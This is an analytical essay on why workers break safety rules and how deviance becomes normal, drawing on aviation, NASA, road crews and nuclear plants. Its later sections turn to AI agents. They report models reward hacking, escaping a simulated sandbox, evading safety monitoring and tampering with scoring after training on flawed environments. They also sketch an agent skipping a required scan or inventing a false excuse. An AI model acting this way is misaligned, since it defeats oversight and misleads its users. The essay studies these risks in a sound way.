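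Pilots are much less willing to follow the common rule that a crew must abandon an unstable approach and try again. Crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches. They landed uneventfully in 87% of cases, and in the other 10% they landed too long, too short or well off the centre of the runway. A crew that ignores the rule will probably land without trouble, but a one-in-ten chance of a bad landing is a good reason to have the rule.

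Compliance also varies widely within a single company. At one airline that Helmreich and colleagues studied, deliberate non-compliance made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another. They suggest that a high figure may reflect disregard for the rules, badly designed procedures or, most likely, both. Air Mobility Command treated its own figures partly as a sign of bad design and simplified its checklists.

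### Rules on the road

Road maintenance crews work with simpler technology and less supervision than pilots. For *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) observed crews at a large British company and interviewed their managers. Most of the rule-breaking was mundane. For example, the company required electricians to work in pairs, with one on the ground looking out for the other and for the public. A safety adviser suspected that the one on the ground usually sat in the vehicle and read a newspaper.

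Some rules reduced one danger but increased another. Ear defenders protect a worker's hearing but make it harder to notice an approaching lorry. The company also required hard hats on all sites, including motorways, where little could fall on workers. Workers who ran across three lanes of traffic to put out signs had to hold on to their hats. The company eventually allowed exceptions, but crews were still complaining about the rule during Iszatt-White's research.

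Iszatt-White distinguishes two types of risk, which helps explain when strict rules are useful. Some risks are unpredictable, and no procedure removes them. In one case, a crew had closed a lane exactly as the regulations required, but a driver had a heart attack, went through the cones and killed two people. Workers facing this kind of danger need to stay alert and adjust to what they see. Other risks are invisible because the harm comes years later. Vibrating tools can permanently damage the hands, but workers told Iszatt-White that they had used them for 20 years without trouble. A fixed daily limit is safer than a worker's own judgement in such cases, because experience is misleading.

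But the limit only works if people observe it. One foreman exceeded it while using a chainsaw to get a late tree-clearing job back on schedule, and developed a vibration injury. Managers congratulated the foreman on catching up, although they knew the site had only one saw operator and could have worked out that one person couldn't have done that much sawing within the limit.

Informal methods don't always break rules. In the Dutch air force squadron, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork. Staff began putting all the necessary information on one page, which Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues judged to be within the rules and much more productive. Managers who count every unofficial practice as a violation would miss improvements like this one.

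### What causes workarounds

The hospital, cockpit and road studies suggest five main causes of workarounds. Tight rules contribute to each in a different way.

| Cause | Example | Contribution of tight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken equipment | A scanner's battery dies, or a patient has no wristband | They don't cause the fault, but they stop the work if they accept only one method |
| Time pressure | A foreman exceeds the vibration limit to finish a late job | Each required step takes time, though managers set the deadlines and staffing |
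| Badly written rules | Road crews must wear hard hats where nothing can fall | Detailed rules fit fewer situations |
| Conflicting rules | Ear defenders make it harder to watch out for traffic | More rules create more chances for conflict |
| Convenience | An electrician's partner sits in the vehicle | They make shortcuts more rewarding, but people take shortcuts under loose rules too |

Conflicts between rules are the most direct result of tightness. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules have 45 pairs that might conflict and 20 rules have 190. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to think of the situations in which they could. Tightness also causes many of the cases where a rule doesn't fit the work, although a loose rule can be badly written too.

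Equipment failures are different because a battery can go flat under any rules. They lead to workarounds when the procedure accepts only one kind of evidence. Scanning a wristband is meant to ensure that the right patient gets the drug, but the computer checks only that someone has scanned the right barcode. If there is no usable wristband, a nurse may know exactly who the patient is and still be unable to pass the check. A nurse who scans a copy of the barcode on the doorframe can pass it without going near the patient. In the terms introduced earlier, the scan is a prescribed path that stands in for a limit on effects, and a workaround can follow the path without staying within the limit, or the reverse.

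It is hard to say how common each cause is. In Koppel's logs, nurses explained 77% of medicine overrides by reporting only that the barcode would not scan, and another 16% by a missing or unreadable barcode. They attributed only 35 of almost 32,000 overrides to scanning being slower or more difficult than other methods. The logs may understate the role of convenience, because nurses chose the explanations themselves and "won't scan" is easier to admit than "takes too long". From their wider research, Koppel and colleagues concluded that most workarounds were attempts to save time.

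The right remedy for a workaround depends on its cause. Replacing scanner batteries won't change the behavior of a nurse who finds scanning tedious, nor will discipline fix a missing wristband. Some obstacles in Koppel's study came from attempts to improve compliance, such as when someone covered barcodes with labels reminding nurses to scan them. Koppel and colleagues recommend making the approved method easier than the workaround wherever possible, and coaching staff instead of punishing them where it isn't.

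An organisation can also tell workers to stop when they can't follow the procedure. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) studied how this works in practice over three months at a water utility. Havinga joined six repair crews on their shifts and found that they often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. The crews found this easy when the other crew was better equipped, and didn't think of it as a safety decision.

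Crews might consider stopping when they couldn't follow a procedure, but they seldom did. They expected the next crew to face the same obstacle, so handing over the job would delay it without making it safer. Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that written rules, assertiveness training or a formal right to stop work are the best ways to get crews to stop. They suggest giving crews another way to get the job done that the crews can arrange themselves.

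## How does breaking a rule become normal practice?

People usually start using a workaround to get past one obstacle. If nothing bad follows, they may use it again, and eventually they may stop seeing it as an exception. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986.

Each of Challenger's two boosters consisted of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint between segments. That morning the O-rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the side of the booster.

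### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The designers expected that hot gas would never reach the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, reacted as gas reached them on one flight after another.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches | The next flight's readiness review did not discuss it |
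| February 1984 | Gas eroded O-rings in two joints | NASA accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas got past main O-rings in both boosters and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main O-ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a "launch constraint" and waived it before each later flight |

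The limit of 0.090 inches came from a calculation of the worst damage that a jet of gas could do. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, so the margin was about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the limit. Managers concluded that this O-ring had never been able to seal and that the leak test before launch had missed the fault because its pressure was too low, so they raised the pressure.

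The engineers already knew that the leak test blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and that the holes focused hot gas into jets. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints, more than half of the flights did. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 88% as NASA raised the pressure in two steps.

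*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially recorded it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone intending it to.

A simple formula shows the effect. Let *L*<sub>n</sub> be the worst damage that engineers accept before flight *n*, and *d*<sub>n</sub> the damage they find afterward. If the shuttle returns safely and they accept what they find, then

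*L*<sub>n+1</sub> = max(*L*<sub>n</sub>, *d*<sub>n</sub>).

The limit can rise but never fall. The formula leaves out the engineers' tests and repairs, which made each decision look more reasonable. After a repair, a few flights without damage seemed to confirm that the problem was under control.

Safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 8%.

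On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected because of the forecast cold, which left Challenger's joints at 31°F by liftoff. According to Columbia Magazine, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. The managers looked only at earlier flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Commission also counted the undamaged flights and found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

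### NASA mostly followed its own rules

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before. Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan at first held a similar view and planned to use Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. More than a year into her research, she examined the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and found that NASA's rules had allowed all three.

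At NASA, for example, a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded an exception after that review, although an outsider might think waiving a constraint meant ignoring it. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle because NASA required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had themselves written the earlier analyses that found the O-rings safe to fly, so managers had not spent years overruling them.

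NASA did break some rules. Booster managers did not report the launch constraint to a higher level of management, and nobody entered the 1981 damage in the tracking system. But these lapses don't explain why engineers who knew about the damage kept accepting more of it.

In Vaughan's explanation, managers and engineers both saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of engineering. One booster manager recalled spending far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

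Challenger is weak evidence that tight rules lead to rule-breaking, because NASA's required reviews and signatures stayed in place while the limit on damage kept loosening. The procedures may even have made the change harder to notice. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that NASA's staff believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. Higher-level reviews also received less detail. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the O-rings, but the top-level review received a single page that did not mention temperature.

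After the accident NASA rewrote procedures, built new databases and set up a safety office. Seventeen years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a foam strike. Vaughan found the same pattern, with engineers treating foam damage as normal because earlier shuttles had survived it. The official investigation reached the same conclusion, but Vaughan worked on its staff, so it isn't independent support for the theory.

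### Practical drift

At NASA the official standard changed, but in other cases the written rule stays the same while people gradually stop following it in their daily work. The researcher Scott Snook called this "practical drift" after studying how American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 peacekeepers.

In *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, Leemann (2011) summarises Snook's explanation as a cycle. Designers write rules for the worst case, in which every group's actions immediately affect the others. When work begins, people follow the rules, although the groups seldom depend on each other that closely. With experience, each group adapts the rules to its own tasks, and its members learn the adapted version from one another. Then a rare event makes the groups depend closely on each other, and their separate habits no longer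 fit together. Managers respond by tightening the rules, and the cycle starts over.

The danger arises partly because, as Snook observed, members of a group expect everyone outside it to follow the original rules, even when they no longer do so themselves. Suppose a company wants both the author and the sender of a report to check it for personal data. Most reports contain none, so the author stops checking because the sender will do it, and the sender stops because the author has done it. If each check independently catches 90% of problems, two checks miss 1% and one misses 10%. Each person believes that skipping their own check raises the share of missed problems to 10%, but since neither checks, they miss all of them.

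Dekker adds that organisations can easily measure what they gain from a shortcut, such as punctuality, but not how much safety they give up. Managers may therefore reward the drift without knowing it exists.

Snook argued that tighter rules create more potential for drift. This is partly true by definition, since a very strict rule starts further from ordinary practice. Snook's evidence is a detailed study of one disaster, so it can't show how often drift is harmless or how often people keep following strict rules.

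### The skipped check at Bedford

People also abandon rules that take almost no effort to follow. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people aboard died. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft. They would have discovered this if they had checked the controls before takeoff by moving them through their full range, which takes a few seconds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, the jet's flight data showed that the pilots had not done the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

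Other crews mostly followed the same kind of rule. The crash led the National Business Aviation Association to study 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), found that 15% began with only a partial check and 2% without a full, valid one. The Bedford crew skipped more than this one item. In a passage quoted in AIN's *Torqued* (2015), the investigators inferred that the crew did not routinely use the normal checklists.

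This habit is better explained by how rarely the control check finds a problem than by how tight the rule is, because skipping the check almost never has a consequence. The pilots had also flown together for about 12 years, according to Thomasnet's *NTSB Points to Flight Crew Errors as Cause of Business Jet Crash*, so they would seldom have had a new colleague to question them. The jet's recorder held evidence of the skipped checks, but apparently nobody used it to correct the habit.

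A physical safeguard failed too. With the gust lock on, a mechanism should have stopped the throttle levers from moving more than 6°. When investigators tested nine other jets of the same model, the levers moved three to four times that far. The manufacturer had not checked that the mechanism worked as intended, and the US aviation regulator had missed the fault when it certified the aircraft. So even a hard limit that doesn't depend on the crew's habits needs to be tested.

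### How an AI agent's standards could drift

In these cases, a lowered standard persisted from one occasion to the next through things like NASA's paperwork or two pilots' shared habits. An AI agent often begins a session with no memory of earlier ones, so a lowered standard has to persist in some other way. Within a long session, it can persist through the text the model has already read and written. Training can carry it into every later session, and so can the people who supervise agents.

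A decline in compliance is normalization of deviance only when someone accepts a departure from a standard because earlier departures turned out fine, and the departure then becomes the new standard.

### Prohibitions in long sessions

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stop obeying prohibitions as a session gets longer. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent investigated a simulated software fault. Early in the session, it read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary, which software checked for violations. In some trials, the agent also had 20 extra tools, whose descriptions added about 10,000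 tokens to its input.

Without the extra tools, the model Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, yet it included the incident number every time. Other rules show a less consistent pattern. The table gives compliance without the extra tools at turns 5 and 25 for the four models whose results Gamage recorded rule by rule.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 |
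|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

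Most of the prohibitions held up well, and Qwen often failed to follow one of the requirements. The large declines involve two formatting habits, mostly in two models. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a response broke any rule. Without the extra tools, the share of responses that broke a rule rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 and varied between 3% and 33% for GPT-4.1, with no clear trend. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial from the start. Most of these percentages come from about 30 trials, so small changes may be due to chance.

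The experiment also did not test any safety rules. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as a ban on bullet points and should weaken in the same way. But Gamage deliberately chose rules that models' safety training does not cover, and that training could make the password ban more durable.

Gamage favors the explanation that the model pays less attention to the policy as other text accumulates. That would be closer to forgetting than to normalization, because the earlier violations wouldn't make the next one seem acceptable. Gamage also suggests that a response containing a bullet point may act as an example for later ones, since it stays in the session. That would be more like what happened at NASA. An experimenter could test this by replacing the model's earlier responses with compliant ones. If violations late in the session became much rarer, precedent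 would be part of the cause.

Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns, although none of the experiment's three conditions tested this. Developers can avoid the problem for some rules by enforcing them in software, which can keep blocking uploads, for example, however long the session lasts.

### Training that rewards workarounds

Training can change how an agent behaves in every later session. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in practice environments, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it.

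A rare shortcut can quickly become common. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, which is odds of 1 to 99. If each round of training doubles the odds, they reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, and the model uses the shortcut more than half the time. Real training is less regular, but it has the same feedback loop.

The larger worry is that a model trained to cheat on practice tasks will break other rules too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then put it in simulated situations where another language model produced the results of its tool calls. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked other organisations' simulated systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring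 to cheat on a task. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring.

Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It doesn't show how much cheating in an ordinary mix of environments it would take to produce a similar effect, because the researchers had picked environments for their flaws. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to real incidents with its models in 2026, but calls this a hypothesis.

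Anthropic found that the environments that contribute most to misbehaviour include those that a model cannot solve without cheating. If designers block every legitimate route to a reward, training can strengthen only workarounds. An agent trained with a narrow interface can therefore learn to break restrictions if it gets no credit for stopping and reporting the problem.

As in normalization, success here reinforces a departure from the rules, which then spreads to new situations. NASA's engineers examined the departure and judged it acceptable, but here nobody has to. The reward is also more direct, because a successful shortcut raises the model's score, while a safe landing merely gave NASA no reason to stop.

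Developers can also undo this kind of change in a model more easily than an organisation can break its habits. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the training environments.

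### People who approve by habit

The people who supervise agents provide the closest parallel to the process in organisations. When an agent often asks for permission, its users may start approving requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

The Bedford pilots had a similar lack of feedback. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 95% of sessions with 50 requests contain no harmful requests, so a user who approves everything will usually see nothing go wrong. Tight restrictions make this worse when they add requests that are nearly always harmless. But the testers may simply have been inattentive. NASA's engineers studied the damage closely and judged it acceptable, while a tester who approves a dangerous command may not have noticed what it does.

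A standing permission is more like NASA's waivers. When a user tells an agent to stop asking about a type of command, an exception the user once considered case by case becomes the rule. The permission may also still apply after the user has forgotten why it seemed safe. Most users of Anthropic's coding agent had loosened its checks in this or a similar way. The published figures don't show whether they did this gradually, as they had more sessions without harm, or all at once, because the prompts annoyed them.

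Something similar may have happened among the people who check training environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. When Anthropic paused changes to its environments for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

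As at NASA, people saw a warning, reviewed it and accepted the risk while production continued. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't reported whether reviewers became more lenient over time, which would distinguish drift from ordinary mistakes. It could find out by adding environments with known flaws to the review queue and tracking how many of them reviewers dismiss each month.

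## What happens when a strict procedure meets a situation nobody foresaw?

At NASA and at Bedford, people departed from standards that still suited the work. Following a strict procedure can also go wrong when something happens that its writers did not foresee.

### Swissair 111

Dekker's example of the double bind is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed on September 2, 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. Relying on a January 1999 newspaper article, Dekker contrasts the two pilots. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke checklists, and put off deciding whether to dump fuel. In Dekker's reading, the captain's rule-following had less and less to do with what was happening to the aircraft.

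We can check this reading against the official investigation. The table gives the main events from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* and the report's estimate of the earliest possible landing.

| Minutes after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:37 | The pilots report smoke and ask to divert |
| 4:58 | They choose Halifax and begin to descend |
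| 10:16 | They decide to dump fuel |
| 13:07 | The captain carries out the first item on a smoke checklist |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects, and other systems start to fail |
| 14:04 | The pilots declare an emergency |
| About 16 | Earliest possible landing at Halifax |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the water |

The estimate assumes that the pilots began an emergency descent at the ideal moment, which was also when they first reported smoke, and that nothing on the aircraft malfunctioned. But systems began to fail nearly three minutes before the aircraft could have landed. In the last five minutes, the fire also disabled the slats, the wing surfaces that allow an aircraft to fly slowly, and it may have disabled some of the brakes. The Board concluded that the pilots could not have kept control long enough to land safely even if they had hurried from the start, so the co-pilot's plan would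 not have saved the aircraft.

The evidence also doesn't show a crew absorbed in checklists. The recorders gave no sign that the pilots had completed any item on the checklist for air-conditioning smoke, although they would not have captured its first item. The pilots took their time mainly because they thought the smoke came from the air conditioning, which seldom puts an aircraft in immediate danger. If the smoke was harmless, a rushed night landing was the greater risk, because the pilots didn't know the airport, the aircraft was too heavy, and the flight attendants were serving a meal.

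The fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the pilots could not see it and the aircraft had no smoke detectors. The Board attributed the mistake about the air conditioning to the crew's reliance on sight and smell (findings reproduced by the US Federal Aviation Administration, 2022). Better sensors might have helped, but nobody knows how much time they would have given the crew, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009).

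Dekker could not have used the Board's report. The journal accepted Dekker's paper in January 2003, and *Swissair 111*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, dates the report's announcement to March 27 that year.

The procedures were still badly suited to a hidden fire. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin usually took 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the aircraft stayed in the air after the first smell, or longer, and it mentioned landing last. Its first item, switching off the cabin's electrical supply, makes sense if a faulty device is producing the smoke. On this flight it also stopped the fans that had been drawing air away from the cockpit, so the air above the ceiling began flowing toward the pilots. The autopilot failed 24 seconds later. The fire was already growing quickly, but switching off the supply may have brought it into the cockpit sooner.

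*Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, a summary of the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's findings, adds that regulations did not require a plan for fighting fires in flight. The crew therefore had no procedure or training for searching hard for the source of smoke while speeding up their preparations for landing. A better procedure might save a crew with a slower fire, though it would probably not have saved this one.

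### Two fires on the ground and at sea

In August 1949, a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, killed 13 of the 16 firefighters it overtook. Dekker, citing a 1993 study by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, writes that the men who died were those who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

In Weick's account, the foreman ordered the men to drop their tools, so anyone who kept them was disobeying him. The foreman then lit a second fire in the grass ahead, lay down in the burnt patch, and called the others to join him, but none did. He survived, as did two men who reached the top of the ridge. Weick argues that the crew had lost its shared understanding of what was happening and who was in charge, so the foreman's idea made no sense to them.

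Weick relied mainly on a book that Norman Maclean published in 1992, more than 40 years after the fire, and those who died could not explain why they kept running. The case is weak evidence against strict procedures, but better evidence that an improvisation may save only the people who understand it.

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, by the psychologist James Reason, describes a clearer failure of a rule. When the North Sea oil and gas platform Piper Alpha caught fire in July 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to gather in the galley, near the top of the living quarters. The galley was in the path of a later fireball, and most of the people who obeyed died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform, and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. We know that this alternative worked for some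 people, although others on the platform may not have been able to get down.

### Nuclear crews in a simulator

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) compared how different crews handled the same emergencies, a comparison that real accidents seldom allow. They analysed 38 sessions in training simulators at two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews at each. Crews had to follow written emergency procedures step by step, but the researchers had chosen emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover.

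In one staged emergency, reactor cooling water leaked into a connected system and from there into another. The plant had a procedure for the first leak, but crews could normally enter it only from one step in a different procedure, where they checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. The researchers timed the leak so that radiation appeared only after crews had passed this step, and the rules did not let them go back. Eight of the nine crews at one plant could not reach the right procedure by following the rules.

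The crews had to work out for themselves where the water was going. Five crews realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because the building around the reactor showed fewer symptoms, such as humidity and radiation, than they expected. At least six studied diagrams of the plant. Three opened the procedure for the leak without meeting the formal condition for using it. All nine eventually found a problem in the first system, and at least seven tried to close off the component leaking into the second.

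A second emergency combined a leaking relief valve with the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. At one plant, a written caution allowed crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, if conditions got worse. Six of the eight crews believed they had to wait for a more explicit criterion. Waiting may have been reasonable, because injection could delay the return of the normal water supply. But Roth and colleagues found little evidence that the crews had weighed this trade-off, and most looked for a rule that told them to act.

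At the other plant, crews restored the water supply and returned to an earlier procedure. One step told them to close the valves through which the water was now flowing, and all eight crews that reached it rightly skipped it. Another step told them to start safety injection if the pressure was below a set level. The pressure was below that level, but all seven crews that got this far skipped the step because they thought the pressure had dropped only because they were cooling the plant. Five crews were right, but in the other two sessions the relief valve was still leaking and the reactor needed the injection.

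One of these two crews later started injection because of a list of criteria that applied at all times rather than at one step. The other had not started it by the end of the session, but most of its members knew the scenario in advance and had left the supervisor to interpret the evidence alone.

A check that applies throughout an emergency is less brittle than one that a crew makes once and cannot return to. The radiation check failed because it came too early, while the permanent list caught a leak that a crew had misjudged. But the permanent list also gave false alarms to five crews without a leak, who met one of its criteria for injection, and one of them immediately started an unnecessary injection.

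Understanding the plant also helped crews follow the procedures. Three of the 20 crews that faced the loss of water missed an instruction to switch to another procedure. Two steps later, each reached an instruction that made no sense in the situation, realised its mistake and went back.

The study shows that a crew may need to understand a situation even to know which procedure to follow. It can't show how often real emergencies go beyond the written procedures, because the researchers chose the ones in the study for their difficulty. It also had no comparison group working without procedures.

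### Automation that overrules the crew

Software can enforce a rule more strictly than a supervisor can. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered crews when something went wrong. Woods lists among their findings that automated systems can constrain, counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation.

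Suppose a faulty sensor indicates that an aircraft is about to stall, and an automated system pushes the nose down. The pilots pull it back up, but the sensor reading hasn't changed, so the system pushes it down again. The system is following its rule correctly, but the rule relies on false information.

Rayo and colleagues also found that one automated system can hide another's fault by compensating for it. The compensation may gradually put the aircraft into an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from.

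Crews played a central part in resolving these problems by changing which automated systems were active and what each controlled. This was often difficult because crews could be unsure which system controlled a function, or miss a change the automation had made. Control sometimes returned to them late and abruptly, leaving them little time to find the cause.

The eighteen cases show what automation can do to a crew, but not how often, because when automation prevents an accident there is no accident to analyse. Still, the crew can reconfigure only if designers have given them the means to do so, which matters most when the automation is wrong.

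### When adapting was the disaster

On September 30, 1999, workers at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. The approved process used a tall, narrow vessel whose shape prevented a nuclear chain reaction. To save time, the workers poured the uranium solution from buckets into a wider tank. The limit was 2.4 kg of uranium, but the tank soon held about 16 kg, and a chain reaction began. Two workers died from the radiation.

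Dekker mentions Tokaimura as one of the disasters people cite to argue for stricter compliance, and the argument is reasonable here. The workers had little training about chain reactions and probably saw the narrow vessel as just a slow way to mix a solution. But their employer had already replaced part of the approved process with buckets in its own manual, which the regulator had not approved, so following the company's procedures more closely would not have restored the original process.

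In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing a safety device. If the plant lost outside power, the device would run the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes before diesel generators could take over. The operators mistakenly let the reactor's power fall too low, which made it unstable. They continued anyway, switching off one safety system after another to complete the test.

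Reason classes most of what the operators did after the power fell as "mistaken circumvention", which means breaking a good rule through misjudgement. They seem not to have understood the basic physics of the reactor, so they could not tell what protection they were giving up. Reason doesn't put all the blame on them. The test plan required them to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and the engineers running the test wanted to be able to repeat it, which meant bypassing further protections. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency later put more of the blame on the reactor's design, and found that the rules of the time had allowed some of the actions that earlier accounts called violations.

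A strict rule can also push people into dangerous workarounds. British Rail prohibited its shunters, who coupled wagons together, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met. Shunters therefore had to stand between the wagons at that moment to do the job, and several died between the buffers each year. Reason argues that this problem grows as rules are added, because fewer actions are permitted while the work may require as many different actions as before.

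### What separates good improvisation from bad

The nuclear crews that left their water valves open had just opened them to cool the reactor, so they knew what the valves were for and could see that the written step would defeat the procedure's purpose. The workers at Tokaimura did not understand what the narrow vessel protected them from, so they could not judge whether the tank was an acceptable substitute.

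Knowing the purpose of a rule is not enough if people can't tell what is happening. All the crews that skipped safety injection seem to have known what it did. Two of them were wrong because a leaking valve and deliberate cooling both lower the pressure. The Swissair pilots also had to tell a dangerous condition from a harmless one that looked much the same, with even less information.

People also need time to use what they know. Reason describes an accident that has happened several times. Two workers are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from poisonous gas. The other has learned to stay out and radio for help, but impulsively jumps in and collapses too. Practice may help in such cases. Reason believes that good improvisers prepare by imagining how small failures might combine, and that simulators encourage this habit. Even so, Reason has the impression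 that the best troubleshooters are right only about half the time.

Because improvisers are so often wrong, it matters whether they can reverse a decision. In one nuclear crew, which had no leak to deal with, a technical adviser argued that safety injection would do no good. The supervisor agreed but was in the double bind Dekker describes, saying, "I don't want to get in trouble here." The supervisor skipped the step, but told an operator to watch the water level and said the crew would start injection if they could not maintain it. The level recovered. If the crew had been wrong, they could still have followed the original instruction a few minutes later. The workers at Tokaimura had no such chance, because the first clear sign of their mistake was the chain reaction itself.

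Knowing the outcome makes it easy to find these differences afterward. Reason admits that in war, usually only the result of a battle determines whether a commander was right to break the rules. Outcomes also determine which cases people study, as in the 1987 accident study that Dekker criticised. Suppose 1,000 crews smell smoke and only ten of them have a fire. If all 1,000 work through a long checklist, investigators will study the ten fires and find crews that followed a procedure for too long. If all 1,000 rush to land, investigators will also find crews that crashed while trying to escape harmless smoke. The first set of reports would seem to support adapting and the second following the checklist, although the crews faced the same smoke in both scenarios.

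A fairer test is to ask what would have happened if the people involved had done the opposite. The Canadian investigators did this by calculating the earliest possible landing, and Roth and colleagues could compare crews that faced the same emergency. By this test, Piper Alpha is a much better example than Swissair 111 of deaths caused by following a rule.

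## What do AI agents do when the permitted route is blocked?

Most evidence on AI agents comes from simulations, but it is better controlled than evidence from accidents. Researchers can give an agent the same blocked task hundreds of times and compare the results with runs in which nothing failed, whereas investigators can't rerun an oil platform fire to see what would have happened if everyone had ignored the emergency procedure.

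A blocked agent can respond in four main ways. Suppose the scanner fails in the upload task. The agent can stop and tell the user that it hasn't uploaded the report because the scanner is down. It can find a legitimate alternative, such as retrying the scanner or using another approved one. It can work around the limit by uploading the report unscanned. Or it can invent an excuse, for example by telling the user that the receiving website is closed for maintenance.

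Stopping is a real option only if the agent has an honest exit, meaning a permitted way to stop, explain the obstacle truthfully, and hand the task over. An agent can also combine responses, for instance by uploading the report unscanned and then claiming to have scanned it.

### When a protective step fails

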